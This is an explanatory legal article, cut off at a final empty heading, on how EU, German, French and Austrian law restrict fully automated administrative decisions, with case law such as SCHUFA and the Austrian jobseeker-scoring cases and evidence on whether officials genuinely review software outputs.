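# Legal limits on fully automated discretionary decisions by public authorities

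## What a fully automated discretionary decision is, and which laws restrict it

A fully automated discretionary decision is one where the law gives a public authority a choice, such as whether to waive or collect a fee, and software makes that choice without an official looking at the case. The European Union, Germany and France each restrict such decisions in a different way. Many other countries have no general rule. Ferrari Zumbini (2026) compared eleven legal systems in *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* and found that most of them neither define such decisions in statute nor have a general legal basis for automating them.

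An administrative decision (in German, *Verwaltungsakt*) is a binding ruling by a public authority in an individual case, such as a permit, a fee or a benefit award. The jurist Otto Mayer, who shaped the concept, described it in 1895 as an official pronouncement that settles what the law is for one subject in one case (Ludwigs and Velling, 2023, *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*). A chatbot's advice on how to fill in a form is not an administrative decision, because it binds nobody. German lawyers treat traffic-light signals as administrative decisions addressed to everyone at the junction, which makes them an early example of full automation.

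An invented example will help with the finer distinctions. A city's bylaw says that the city "may" waive a fee where payment would cause "undue hardship". The city receives 40,000 requests a year, has three officials to decide them, and wants software to do it instead. Each official would have to handle about 13,300 requests a year, or roughly 60 a day over 220 eight-hour working days. That allows about eight minutes per request, including the time to read the evidence and write the reasons.

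### Discretion, margin of assessment and vague terms

The bylaw has a condition (payment would cause undue hardship) and a consequence (the city may waive the fee). The word "may" makes the consequence discretionary. Even when a resident has proved hardship, the city must still decide whether to waive the fee, and its reasons must fit the bylaw's purpose. A court can check whether the city recognized that it had a choice, stayed within the legal limits and relied on proper reasons, but it does not normally substitute its own preference for the city's.

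"Undue hardship" is part of the condition. It is a vague legal term, but that does not by itself give the authority any freedom. Legally, the question of whether this payment would cause this resident undue hardship has one correct answer, and a court that disagrees with the city's answer replaces it with its own.

A margin of assessment also concerns the condition, but the court reviews the authority's judgement only in part. German courts accept such margins in a limited set of cases, and examination marks are the standard example. The judge checks that the examiners followed the procedure, got the facts right and ignored irrelevant considerations, but does not mark the paper again. The invented bylaw gives the city no such margin in deciding what hardship means.

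Whether the city has discretion depends on the bylaw's wording. If the bylaw said that the city "must" waive the fee in cases of undue hardship, the waiver would be a bound decision, one whose outcome the law fixes once the facts are established, although somebody would still have to work out what undue hardship means. If the bylaw said that the city must waive the fee for anyone with a monthly income below €1,200, the decision would mostly involve comparing the applicant's income with that threshold.

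A decision can therefore be difficult without being discretionary in the legal sense. In *Germany*, a chapter on automated decisions in German law, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) give the example of "prevailing public interest", a phrase that leads to a bound decision but in their view exceeds what algorithms can handle. Conversely, a clause that grants discretion with the word "may" can rest on facts that any database could confirm. Someone who sorts decisions by whether they need human judgement will therefore classify some of them differently from a lawyer who looks for discretion.

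### Software that supports, drafts or issues

Software can play a smaller or larger part in the city's procedure. In its smallest role, it supports the official by adding up the applicant's income, detecting a missing bank statement, or applying a fixed formula to facts that the official has established. German scholars usually mean the last of these when they discuss partial automation. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, German law puts few obstacles in the way of partial automation, but they see a risk that officials will stop exercising their discretion and simply follow the software's recommendation. Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine even against other evidence "automation bias".

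A drafting system writes the whole ruling, including the reasons, and an official approves it. Language models have made such drafts easy to produce. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares these models to a drafting system at the Ming court in China, and argues that whoever drafts a decision also frames the options from which the nominal decision-maker picks. Its modern example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which a lawyer filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had made up. The draft was fluent and correctly formatted, and checking every citation would have taken far more effort than accepting it. This is a single case about a lawyer, not a public official, so it is weak evidence of how often officials approve drafts without checking them. But the same mechanism would seem to apply to an official who has eight minutes per file.

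A decision is fully automated only when software issues it and no person considers the individual case before it takes effect. Laws generally do not define full automation, with Spain the notable exception. Ferrari Zumbini reports that the Spanish statute covers acts that a public body performs entirely by electronic means with no civil servant directly involved. In German law, according to Ludwigs and Velling, automation becomes full rather than partial when the software also collects, evaluates and verifies the facts.

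They add that a decision is still fully automated if a clerk only posts the finished letter, or if an official intervenes without changing the decision's content. But when the software hands a case over to an official who then finishes it, that case is no longer fully automated. One system can thus produce both kinds of decision. If the city's software grants 25,000 waivers outright and sends the other 15,000 requests to the three officials, only the 25,000 waivers are fully automated decisions, as long as the officials do decide the rest. Authorities that automate often split their caseload this way and leave refusals to people.

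### Rule-based and machine-learning systems

How the software reaches its answer is separate from how much of the procedure it automates. *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by the French Defender of Rights, the institution that protects users of public services, distinguishes two main types of algorithm. In what it calls a closed algorithm, a person has written every instruction. The city's version might subtract rent from income, divide the result by the number of people in the household and compare that figure with a threshold. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone who can read the code can find the line that caused a request to be refused. Such systems are often called rule-based.

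With machine learning, people specify the result they want and supply training data, and the program generates the steps to produce it. The city could train a model on ten years of its own waiver decisions without anyone writing a rule about rent. The model would learn whatever pattern best reproduced the old outcomes, including any habits that officials would not want to defend. The language models that draft letters also use machine learning, and depending on their settings, they can produce different wording for the same case when run twice.

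A machine-learning system does not have to keep learning once it is in use. An authority can train a model, test it and freeze it, so that its decision rules do not change until someone installs a new version. A self-revising algorithm changes its own decision rules during use, without the authority's control and approval. People often confuse the two, but French law treats them differently. In German administration the issue has been mostly theoretical. Ludwigs and Velling described self-learning systems in 2023 as a stage not yet reached, and according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, the algorithms used in authorities' decision-making are still primarily deterministic (rule-based).

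### How the restrictions developed

German authorities began to automate mass procedures in finance, social security and personnel management in the 1960s. Jurists were already arguing about whether a machine could produce an administrative decision. Zeidler doubted it in 1959, arguing that an official measure requires an act of human will. Bull replied in 1964 that officials exercise that will when they decide to hand the procedure over to the machine.

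Germany's Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 left the argument unsettled, but its rules on automation, the country's first, made automation easier by relaxing the ordinary duties. For decisions issued "with the help of automatic devices", an authority could skip the hearing, leave off the signature and the official's name, and in some circumstances omit the reasons. Ludwigs and Velling trace these concessions largely to the small storage capacity of computers at the time, a justification they think no longer holds.

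France, by contrast, restricted such decisions in its data protection Act of 6 January 1978, whose definitive text was the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that involved assessing human behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions of that kind could use such processing, but not as their only basis. Article 3 gave everyone a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The Defender of Rights quotes a report for the Senate committee that had warned against automated processes in matters "where nuance, not to say delicacy, is often required".

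The 1978 wording of the French prohibition covered assessments of behaviour made from a profile. It is far from obvious that this included calculating whether a fee would ruin a household's budget. Later accounts, among them Lanna (2026), in *France*, describe that law more broadly, as forbidding fully automated decisions.

*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) explains that the French provision became the model for Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 applied to both companies and the state. It gave every person a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects if the decision rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects. Its examples of such aspects, reproduced in *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016), are work performance, creditworthiness, reliability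 and conduct. A member state could still permit such decisions through a law that protected the person's legitimate interests, so Bygrave (2000) called it a qualified right in *Minding the machine*. This exception for decisions authorised by law has lasted, as has the phrasing as a right, where the French Act had a plain prohibition.

In 2014 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, recommended confirming that human intervention in a decision must be real and not merely formal. In its reply two years later, in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 67500*, the government pointed instead to the transparency duties in the new Law for a Digital Republic. These require an authority to tell people that an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, and to explain the algorithm's rules on request.

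Germany has had a provision on fully automated decisions since 1 January 2017. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Directive in May 2018, and France amended its 1978 Act a month later to allow full automation more widely.

### How EU and national rules fit together

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids, with exceptions, decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person concerned. Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act forbids full automation unless a legal provision permits it and the matter involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. French law forbids full automation unless the authority can meet a set of statutory safeguards. Since a 2018 ruling by the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, it has also forbidden basing a decision solely on an algorithm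 that can revise its own rules without the authority's oversight and validation.

These restrictions depend on different facts, so a system can satisfy one and violate another. Under EU law, the restriction depends on whether a person takes part in the decision. Under section 35a, it depends on what kind of choice the statute leaves open, and under the French ruling, on what kind of software the authority runs.

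The GDPR applies directly in every member state and takes precedence over conflicting national law. But Article 22 leaves room for national law by exempting decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Section 35a requires a separate provision for the matter in hand, such as those German law has for broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration, so it is not itself such an authorisation. Ludwigs and Velling read this requirement as matching the European one. If the invented city were in Germany and a provision let software decide on fee waivers, Article 22 might be satisfied, but section 35a would still rule out full automation because the word "may" gives the authority discretion. The legislature could also lift that restriction, within constitutional limits, because special statutes prevail over the general Procedure Act.

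The rules also differ in scope. The GDPR protects natural persons, so Article 22 would ordinarily not cover a company's request for a waiver, but section 35a would. A German city is also subject to the law of its federal state, or *Land*. According to Ludwigs and Velling's 2023 count, seven of the sixteen *Länder* had copied section 35a and six applied it by reference, while Bavaria had a looser rule of its own and Bremen and Thuringia had no such rule. Tax and social security have separate procedural codes with more open wording.

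Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that included changes to the article. The campaign network EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that the member states' first compromise text had dropped those changes.

### The order of questions

Anyone judging a particular decision can save work by taking the questions in order. For instance, if an official really decides, the restrictions on full automation do not apply, and only the general duties of administrative law and any duties specific to algorithms remain. For the city's fee waivers, the sequence is as follows.

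1. Does the software's output count as a decision based solely on automated processing under EU law?
2. If an official takes part, does that official have the authority, information and time to change the outcome?
3. Does the provision leave the authority discretion or a margin of assessment, or only a vague term to interpret?
4. Can the system change its own decision rules while in use, and who approves the changes?
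5. Does a statute or regulation permit full automation in this matter, and with what safeguards?
6. Can the affected resident get an explanation, reach a human being and challenge the result?

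## Deciding whether a decision counts as fully automated under EU law

Article 22(1) of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions, paragraph 3 sets minimum safeguards for two of them, and paragraph 4 tightens the rules for sensitive data. The article does not mention discretion, so it covers both bound and discretionary decisions. It also applies to private decisions, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, as well as to those of public authorities.

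The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German credit agency whose scores were at issue. In it, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose readings of EU law bind national courts, divided Article 22(1) of the GDPR into three conditions that must all be met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has the required effect.

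### The three conditions

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly. It relies on recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory and non-binding introduction. According to the recital, a decision may include a "measure", and the automatic refusal of an online credit application is an example. The term clearly covers administrative decisions, but an authority can also take a decision in the sense of Article 22 without issuing a binding ruling.

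The second condition refers to automated processing "including profiling". Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for instance their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. The word "including" suggests that processing without profiling also counts, so a rule-based calculation of disposable income would be covered. The operative text does not support a narrower reading, under which a machine that merely applies a rule to undisputed facts would fall outside the article. The argument for that reading is that the 1995 Directive applied only to processing that evaluated personal aspects, and recital 71 still describes the decisions in those terms. Even the narrower reading would hardly help a city that assesses hardship, because that means evaluating someone's economic situation.

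The official guidance on how much human involvement keeps a decision from being "solely" automated predates the judgment. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, adopted guidelines in 2017 and revised them in February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them. Under these guidelines, a controller (the body responsible for the processing) cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them. Oversight must be more than token, and the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines do not bind courts, but supervisory authorities use them.

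The third condition is usually easy to apply to administrative decisions, because a binding ruling has legal effects. The guidelines give the denial of child or housing benefit as an example. The alternative, a similarly significant effect, matters for acts that are not binding rulings, such as placing someone in a category that determines what help they can get.

It is less certain whether a purely favourable decision counts. The English text uses the neutral word "affects", while the German uses *beeinträchtigt* ("impairs"), which lends some support to limiting the article to adverse decisions. However, these words appear only in the second alternative, and a decision that cancels a debt has a legal effect in either language.

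### When a score is already the decision

A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score could itself be the automated decision.

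The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. A credit score estimates how likely someone is to meet payment commitments, and the court considered the concept of a decision broad enough to include it. SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, so it met the requirement that the decision be based solely on automated processing. On the requirement of a legal or similarly significant effect, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

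This changes when a human must be involved for the involvement to count. If the bank's refusal is the decision, a clerk who considers the application takes part in it, and Article 22 may not apply. If the score is the decision, no human has taken part, because the clerk acts only after the score has been produced. The CJEU had a practical reason for treating the score as the decision. Otherwise SCHUFA, which knew how it had arrived at the score, would not have been the decision-maker and would not have owed OQ the information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. The bank might have owed OQ that information but generally would not have had it.

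Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that Article 22 plainly covers a refusal of credit but less clearly covers a score, and that the court resolved the matter by relying on the referring court's description. The word "strongly" is also hard to apply, because the only indication of how strong the influence must be is the phrase "almost all cases", and the judgment gives no percentage or way of measuring it. Even a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions would not prove that the bank followed the score, since a careful clerk working independently would often reach the result that an accurate score indicates.

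The SCHUFA judgment probably also applies to an authority that scores citizens itself and leaves an official to sign, because a signature changes little for the citizen if the score has already settled the outcome. One could argue that the judgment covers only arrangements with a separate scorer. The CJEU described the danger of evasion with three parties in mind, and the gap in protection that worried it does not arise when the same body produces and uses the score, since that body can explain both.

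### The Austrian jobseeker scores

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, took that view two weeks after SCHUFA, in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). The case concerned AMAS, a system that the country's public employment service, the AMS, had been developing since 2016 and wanted to make compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. A statistical model calculated how likely a jobseeker was to be in work for a given number of days within a given period. It used age group, gender, country group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupation, career history, the regional labour market and the length of the person's case. It left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing.

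The result placed each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. An adviser was to discuss this result with the jobseeker and then make the final assignment. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, people with medium prospects were to get the most support. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the low group would have kept access to 90 to 95% of support measures but not to expensive specialised training.

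The data protection authority investigated on its own initiative and, in August 2020, banned the system from January 2021 unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. It argued mainly that profiling produced new information about people, which a statute would have to authorise expressly. It also considered the system to be in breach of Article 22. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to the advisers, but considered that these guidelines were not binding or open to outside review, and that an adviser might rely on the score alone in individual cases.

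The Federal Administrative Court, which hears appeals against the data protection authority's decisions, lifted the ban in December 2020. It found that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention, and that the AMS guidelines clearly gave the final decision to the adviser. The authority had argued that shortened appointments would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The court answered that this concerned possible misuse of the system and did not affect whether the processing itself was lawful.

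The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not uphold that distinction on appeal, though it agreed with the employment service on two points. First, advising jobseekers is not an exercise of state power, because the service cannot compel anyone in that role and nobody has a legal claim to a particular support plan. A stricter Austrian rule on data processing by authorities therefore did not apply. Second, the statute describing the service's tasks was clear enough to permit the processing under the GDPR's general rules, even for health data.

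AMAS could still fall under Article 22, even though it produced nothing resembling an administrative decision. Following SCHUFA, the court held that the score would itself be an automated decision if it was decisive in assigning the jobseeker to a group and thereby affected them significantly. The adviser's final say did not rule this out, because the lender in SCHUFA also had the final say. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the score, but the score could still be decisive. The court sent the case back because the lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them.

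On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again found for the employment service. According to PPC Land, it held that advisers played a substantive part because they always interviewed the jobseeker first and were allowed, even required, to depart from the score when their own assessment differed. The software could not overwrite their corrections. Advisers could read an explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague to check its plausibility. The service also monitored how often advisers made changes, so that it could step in if they simply accepted the results. The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, but the court replied that it saw no indication that advisers treated the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls.

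This may not answer the question that the higher court had sent back. Guidelines, training and monitoring describe how advisers should use a score, but the test under SCHUFA is how far the score determines the result. The best evidence of that would be how often advisers changed a classification, and in which cases. In the employment service's defence, AMAS never went into compulsory use, so any such figures would have come from a pilot. Still, an authority that already runs its system at full scale would be unwise to rely on a handbook if its records showed that officials almost never depart from the score.

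The ruling allowed no ordinary appeal, but the data protection authority could still seek an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). VOL.AT reports that the AMS had already had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, losing almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said that the service would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of the regression calculations used then.

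On 25 September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority ruled against the credit agency KSV1870, whose score had led an energy supplier to reject a customer automatically, with no adviser involved. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the authority treated the calculation and transmission of the score as a prohibited automated decision.

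The Austrian courts have also set a minimum requirement for finding an automated decision. In a dispute about a credit agency's duty to disclose information, the Federal Administrative Court had thought it sufficient that the agency's scores were generally an important factor for its clients. Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), decided on 11 June, overturned that judgment, holding that a court must identify a concrete decision about the person and establish that the score decisively guided it. This requirement will rarely help a public authority, because a citizen who has received a refusal can point to a concrete decision. It may help an authority that calculates scores and then does nothing with them.

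### A prohibition or a right to be invoked

Article 22 uses the word "right" and is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, alongside access and erasure, which people have to request. This suggests that an authority could automate its procedure and involve an official only when someone objects. On that reading, Article 22 would have little practical effect, because most people do not object to most letters from an authority.

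The rest of Article 22 fits badly with the reading that its restriction applies only to people who invoke it. On that reading, a legislature would hardly need to authorise automated decisions for everyone else, and asking for explicit consent would make little sense because silence would be enough. Paragraph 3 also grants a right to human intervention in decisions that come under an exception, which would add little if the general rule already gave people human intervention on request. The Working Party's guidelines treated Article 22 as a prohibition for reasons like these.

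The CJEU has since agreed, describing paragraph 1 as a prohibition in principle and holding that nobody needs to invoke a breach of it individually. If German law provided no valid exception for SCHUFA's scoring, the company would be in breach automatically. This largely settles the argument for public authorities, which must have an exception in place before the software issues its first decision and cannot infer consent from a lack of complaints. A supervisory authority does not have to wait for a complaint either, as the investigation of AMAS illustrates.

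### The exceptions and their safeguards

Article 22(2) of the GDPR permits a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Authorities that issue rulings do not normally act under a contract. Consent is rarely a safe basis either, because under recital 43 it is unlikely to be freely given where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when one party is a public authority. Most authorities therefore depend on legal authorisation under Article 22(2)(b).

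Such a law must allow the automated decision and must itself lay down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. A general description of an authority's tasks is not enough. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof considered the Austrian employment service statute precise enough to permit the data processing itself, but found nothing in it that authorised an automated decision. It left open whether some other provision might do so. In the court's view, the legal basis need not be an act of parliament, but it must be clear, precise and foreseeable in its application. Austria's 2026 law permitting full automation did not yet exist when the court ruled.

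Lawyers have disagreed about which safeguards the authorising law must contain. Paragraph 3 requires at least that people can obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision, but it mentions only decisions based on contract or consent. Read literally, it lets a legislature acting under paragraph 2(b) choose other protections, such as an ordinary appeal without any right to have an official look at the case first. Recital 71, however, calls for safeguards "in any case", including human intervention, and does not exclude decisions authorised by law.

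The SCHUFA judgment follows the recital. National law must provide at least the three rights in paragraph 3 and must also oblige the controller to use appropriate statistical methods, minimise and correct errors, secure the data and prevent discrimination. This may not settle the dispute, because the judgment also repeats that the minimum in paragraph 3 applies to contract and consent, and the court could have answered the Wiesbaden court's question without listing the safeguards. A government could use these points to defend a weaker law, although few would want to base a mass procedure on that argument.

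Recital 71 also mentions an explanation of the individual decision, which the CJEU did not include in its list. People can instead rely on their right of access to information about the logic involved. The court explained what this right covers in its 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

Even if a national law passes these tests, the processing must also comply with the GDPR's general principles, including accuracy and using no more data than necessary, and it needs a legal ground in Article 6. For public authorities, this will usually be a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority, and national legislatures have room to specify the details of both.

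Paragraph 4 adds a stricter rule for the GDPR's special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and trade union membership. Even where an exception applies, a fully automated decision may not rest on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The law must be proportionate and contain specific safeguards. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof accepted that getting people into work is a substantial public interest, so this condition can be met. An authority must check for this separately, which is easy to overlook because sensitive data often arrive in attachments that nobody asked for.

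### The proposal to reword the article

The European Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 (Schmidl, 2025, *Digitales Omnibus-Paket der Europäischen Kommission*, in the Austrian data protection authority's newsletter). Instead of opening with a right, as the existing article does, the proposed Article 22 stated when a decision with legal or similarly significant effects may rest solely on automated processing. It kept the three existing grounds and clarified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

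EDRi (2026) criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Companies could have gained considerably, because the clarification about contracts would have made the contract exception easier to use. Public authorities would have gained much less, because they would still have needed an authorising law with suitable safeguards, and after SCHUFA it already mattered much less whether citizens must first object.

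The member states were unconvinced. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, went to national delegates for a meeting a week later. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), it appeared to drop the changes to Article 22 and several other amendments to core parts of the GDPR. A revised compromise followed on 27 May, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Business groups continued to press for more, and SP ČR (2026), the Czech industry confederation, still listed Article 22(1) and (2) in its June comments on the Council's position.

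In the same month, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) expected the Council to deliver less reform than the Commission had proposed, as the file moved to the European Parliament. The Council cannot settle the wording of Article 22 alone, because the Parliament decides on an equal footing with it (European Parliament, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*). Courts and authorities have to apply the original text until an amending regulation takes effect, so anyone assessing a decision should check whether it was made before that date.

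### The fee waivers

The invented city's software grants 25,000 waivers a year. Each waiver is a decision made without any official taking part, and it has a legal effect because it cancels a debt. On the wording of Article 22, the city therefore needs an exception, even though hardly any of these residents will complain. The bylaw does not provide one, because it neither allows software to decide nor sets any safeguards. The same defect would be much more likely to reach court if the city also automated refusals.

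The other 15,000 requests go to the three officials. Each handles 5,000 a year, or about 23 per working day, which leaves around 21 minutes per request. If the software only adds up the resident's income and passes on the file, the official decides. One could object that an income figure may also settle the outcome, and that SCHUFA would then turn every calculation into a decision. The judgment does not distinguish sums from predictions, but doing so would be sensible, because an official can check a sum against the bank statements and has nothing comparable for checking a prediction.

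Suppose the software gives each request a hardship score from 0 to 100, and 6,000 of the requests score below 40. If officials refuse 5,900 of them, the city is in much the same position as the banks in SCHUFA, and the score probably counts as the decision, whoever signs the letter. If they refuse 3,600, the score looks like one consideration among several. The law sets no cut-off between these figures. To test whether officials are deferring to the score, the city could have them decide a few hundred requests without seeing it. If they refused the same proportion of low-scoring requests, their agreement with the score would be due more to its accuracy than to deference.

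Some residents will prove hardship with hospital bills or a doctor's letter. A fully automated decision based on these documents would use health data, so the city would need a law that also satisfies paragraph 4. The city could avoid this problem by sending every request that contains medical evidence to an official, provided the software can reliably recognise such evidence and the official actually makes the decision.

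Instead of using a score, the city might have a language model draft each refusal for an official to approve. Neither SCHUFA nor the Austrian cases dealt with drafts. But the Verwaltungsgerichtshof asked whether the result of automated processing decisively guides a later decision, and that question is not limited to probabilities. A drafted refusal, complete with reasons, could guide an official at least as strongly as a score. To stay outside Article 22, the city would have to show what its officials contribute to the outcome beyond approving the text.

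## Checking whether the official really decides

Most restrictions on full automation still apply to a decision signed by an official if the official did not really make it. Whether officials in a given office really decide is a question of fact, and there is some evidence on how officials behave when they receive a result from software.

### Records from working systems

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The software, described in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor asked the other 16 questions and ticked answers from a fixed list. About a third of people received the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes,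 and nobody could appeal against a profile.

Counsellors were allowed to change the computed profile, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had made a change at least once. Both figures can be true because counsellors handled many cases. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, so if each counsellor had profiled all of them once, 0.58% would come to one or two changes per counsellor. The share of counsellors who had ever changed a profile is therefore very weak evidence of how they treated a typical case.

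Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the low rate partly to the extra work of changing a profile. Counsellors had to type a justification for a change, but not for accepting the profile. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all changes, and the ministry could inspect them. Counsellors also had little time, with interviews in December 2014 averaging 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, more than two-thirds of interviews took four minutes or less.

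The job centres' own opinion of the system casts doubt on another explanation, that the profiles were nearly always right. In a 2016 survey of 327 offices, reported in gov.pl's *Faster help from the employment office* (2019), 44.6% said that profiling did not allow them to give better help, and another 21.4% found its usefulness hard to judge. An office could consider a profile accurate and still dislike its consequences, so the survey does not show how many profiles were wrong.

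The 0.58% also leaves out much of the counsellors' influence. Homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers for why someone might struggle to find work, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or a lack of job-search skills for homeless people. Staff at one office said they made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Counsellors exercised this judgement while entering the data, and the software did not record it as a change, nor could the unemployed person see it.

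Override rates also do not show whether the official or the machine was right. Police trials of live facial recognition in London are more informative, because an identity check usually showed within minutes whether a match was correct. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, uses them as evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who observed six of the trials, counted 42 matches that they could assess. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and considered 26 good enough to act on. They managed to stop 22 people, and only eight were the person the software had named. The officers rejected more than a third of the matches, which looks like active review, but they were still wrong about most of the people they stopped.

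For a time, a fault in the software used by staff who screen reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, displayed incorrect risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners also knew what the caller had alleged, so they could compare the score with other information, which an official who sees only the score cannot do.

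### Experiments with officials and the public

Experiments can test for automation bias because researchers choose what advice people see and know whether it is any good. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) did this in the Netherlands by giving participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

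A second experiment repeated this result and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from a machine or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. When they ran the test with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and no selective adherence either. The researchers suspect that officials had recently become more alert to discrimination because of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. If so, the same officials might have behaved differently two years earlier.

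Dutch police officers also seem to be selective. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system and found that they followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on the officers' trust in them. This weakens the case for adding on-screen explanations to make review effective.

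The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment in Italy and Germany in 2023, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed addition and play a game in which they could repay a lender or keep the money. They trained models to predict who would do well. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

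The professionals followed the fair and the generic model equally often, but neither very often. Even when the model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

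The generic model's advice still biased decisions. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, but those who received the advice tended to choose men and also discriminated against Italians. This happened even though they overrode clear recommendations nearly half the time. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the work, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment also suggests that a high override rate in a real office does not prove good review.

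None of these experiments found people blindly following a machine, but Polish counsellors almost never disagreed with theirs. Working conditions probably explain much of the difference. The participants in the experiments had no queue to get through, and disagreeing with the advice took no more work than agreeing, even where it lowered their pay. In Poland, a counsellor who disagreed had to do extra work that the ministry could inspect. Sztandar-Sztanderska returned to the Polish system in *How context matters* (2025), which groups the influences on staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and criticises earlier research for concentrating on cognitive limits. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' seminar notice *Human in the loop* still describes the Polish staff as over-relying on the algorithm. Both accounts can be right, because people can rely too much on a machine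 simply because their office makes it difficult to disagree.

Short experiments also cannot measure how deference changes with practice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study made 12 choices each, whereas an official may approve thousands of proposals a year and get used to finding nothing wrong. That would make deference more common in offices than in experiments.

### Drafts written by language models

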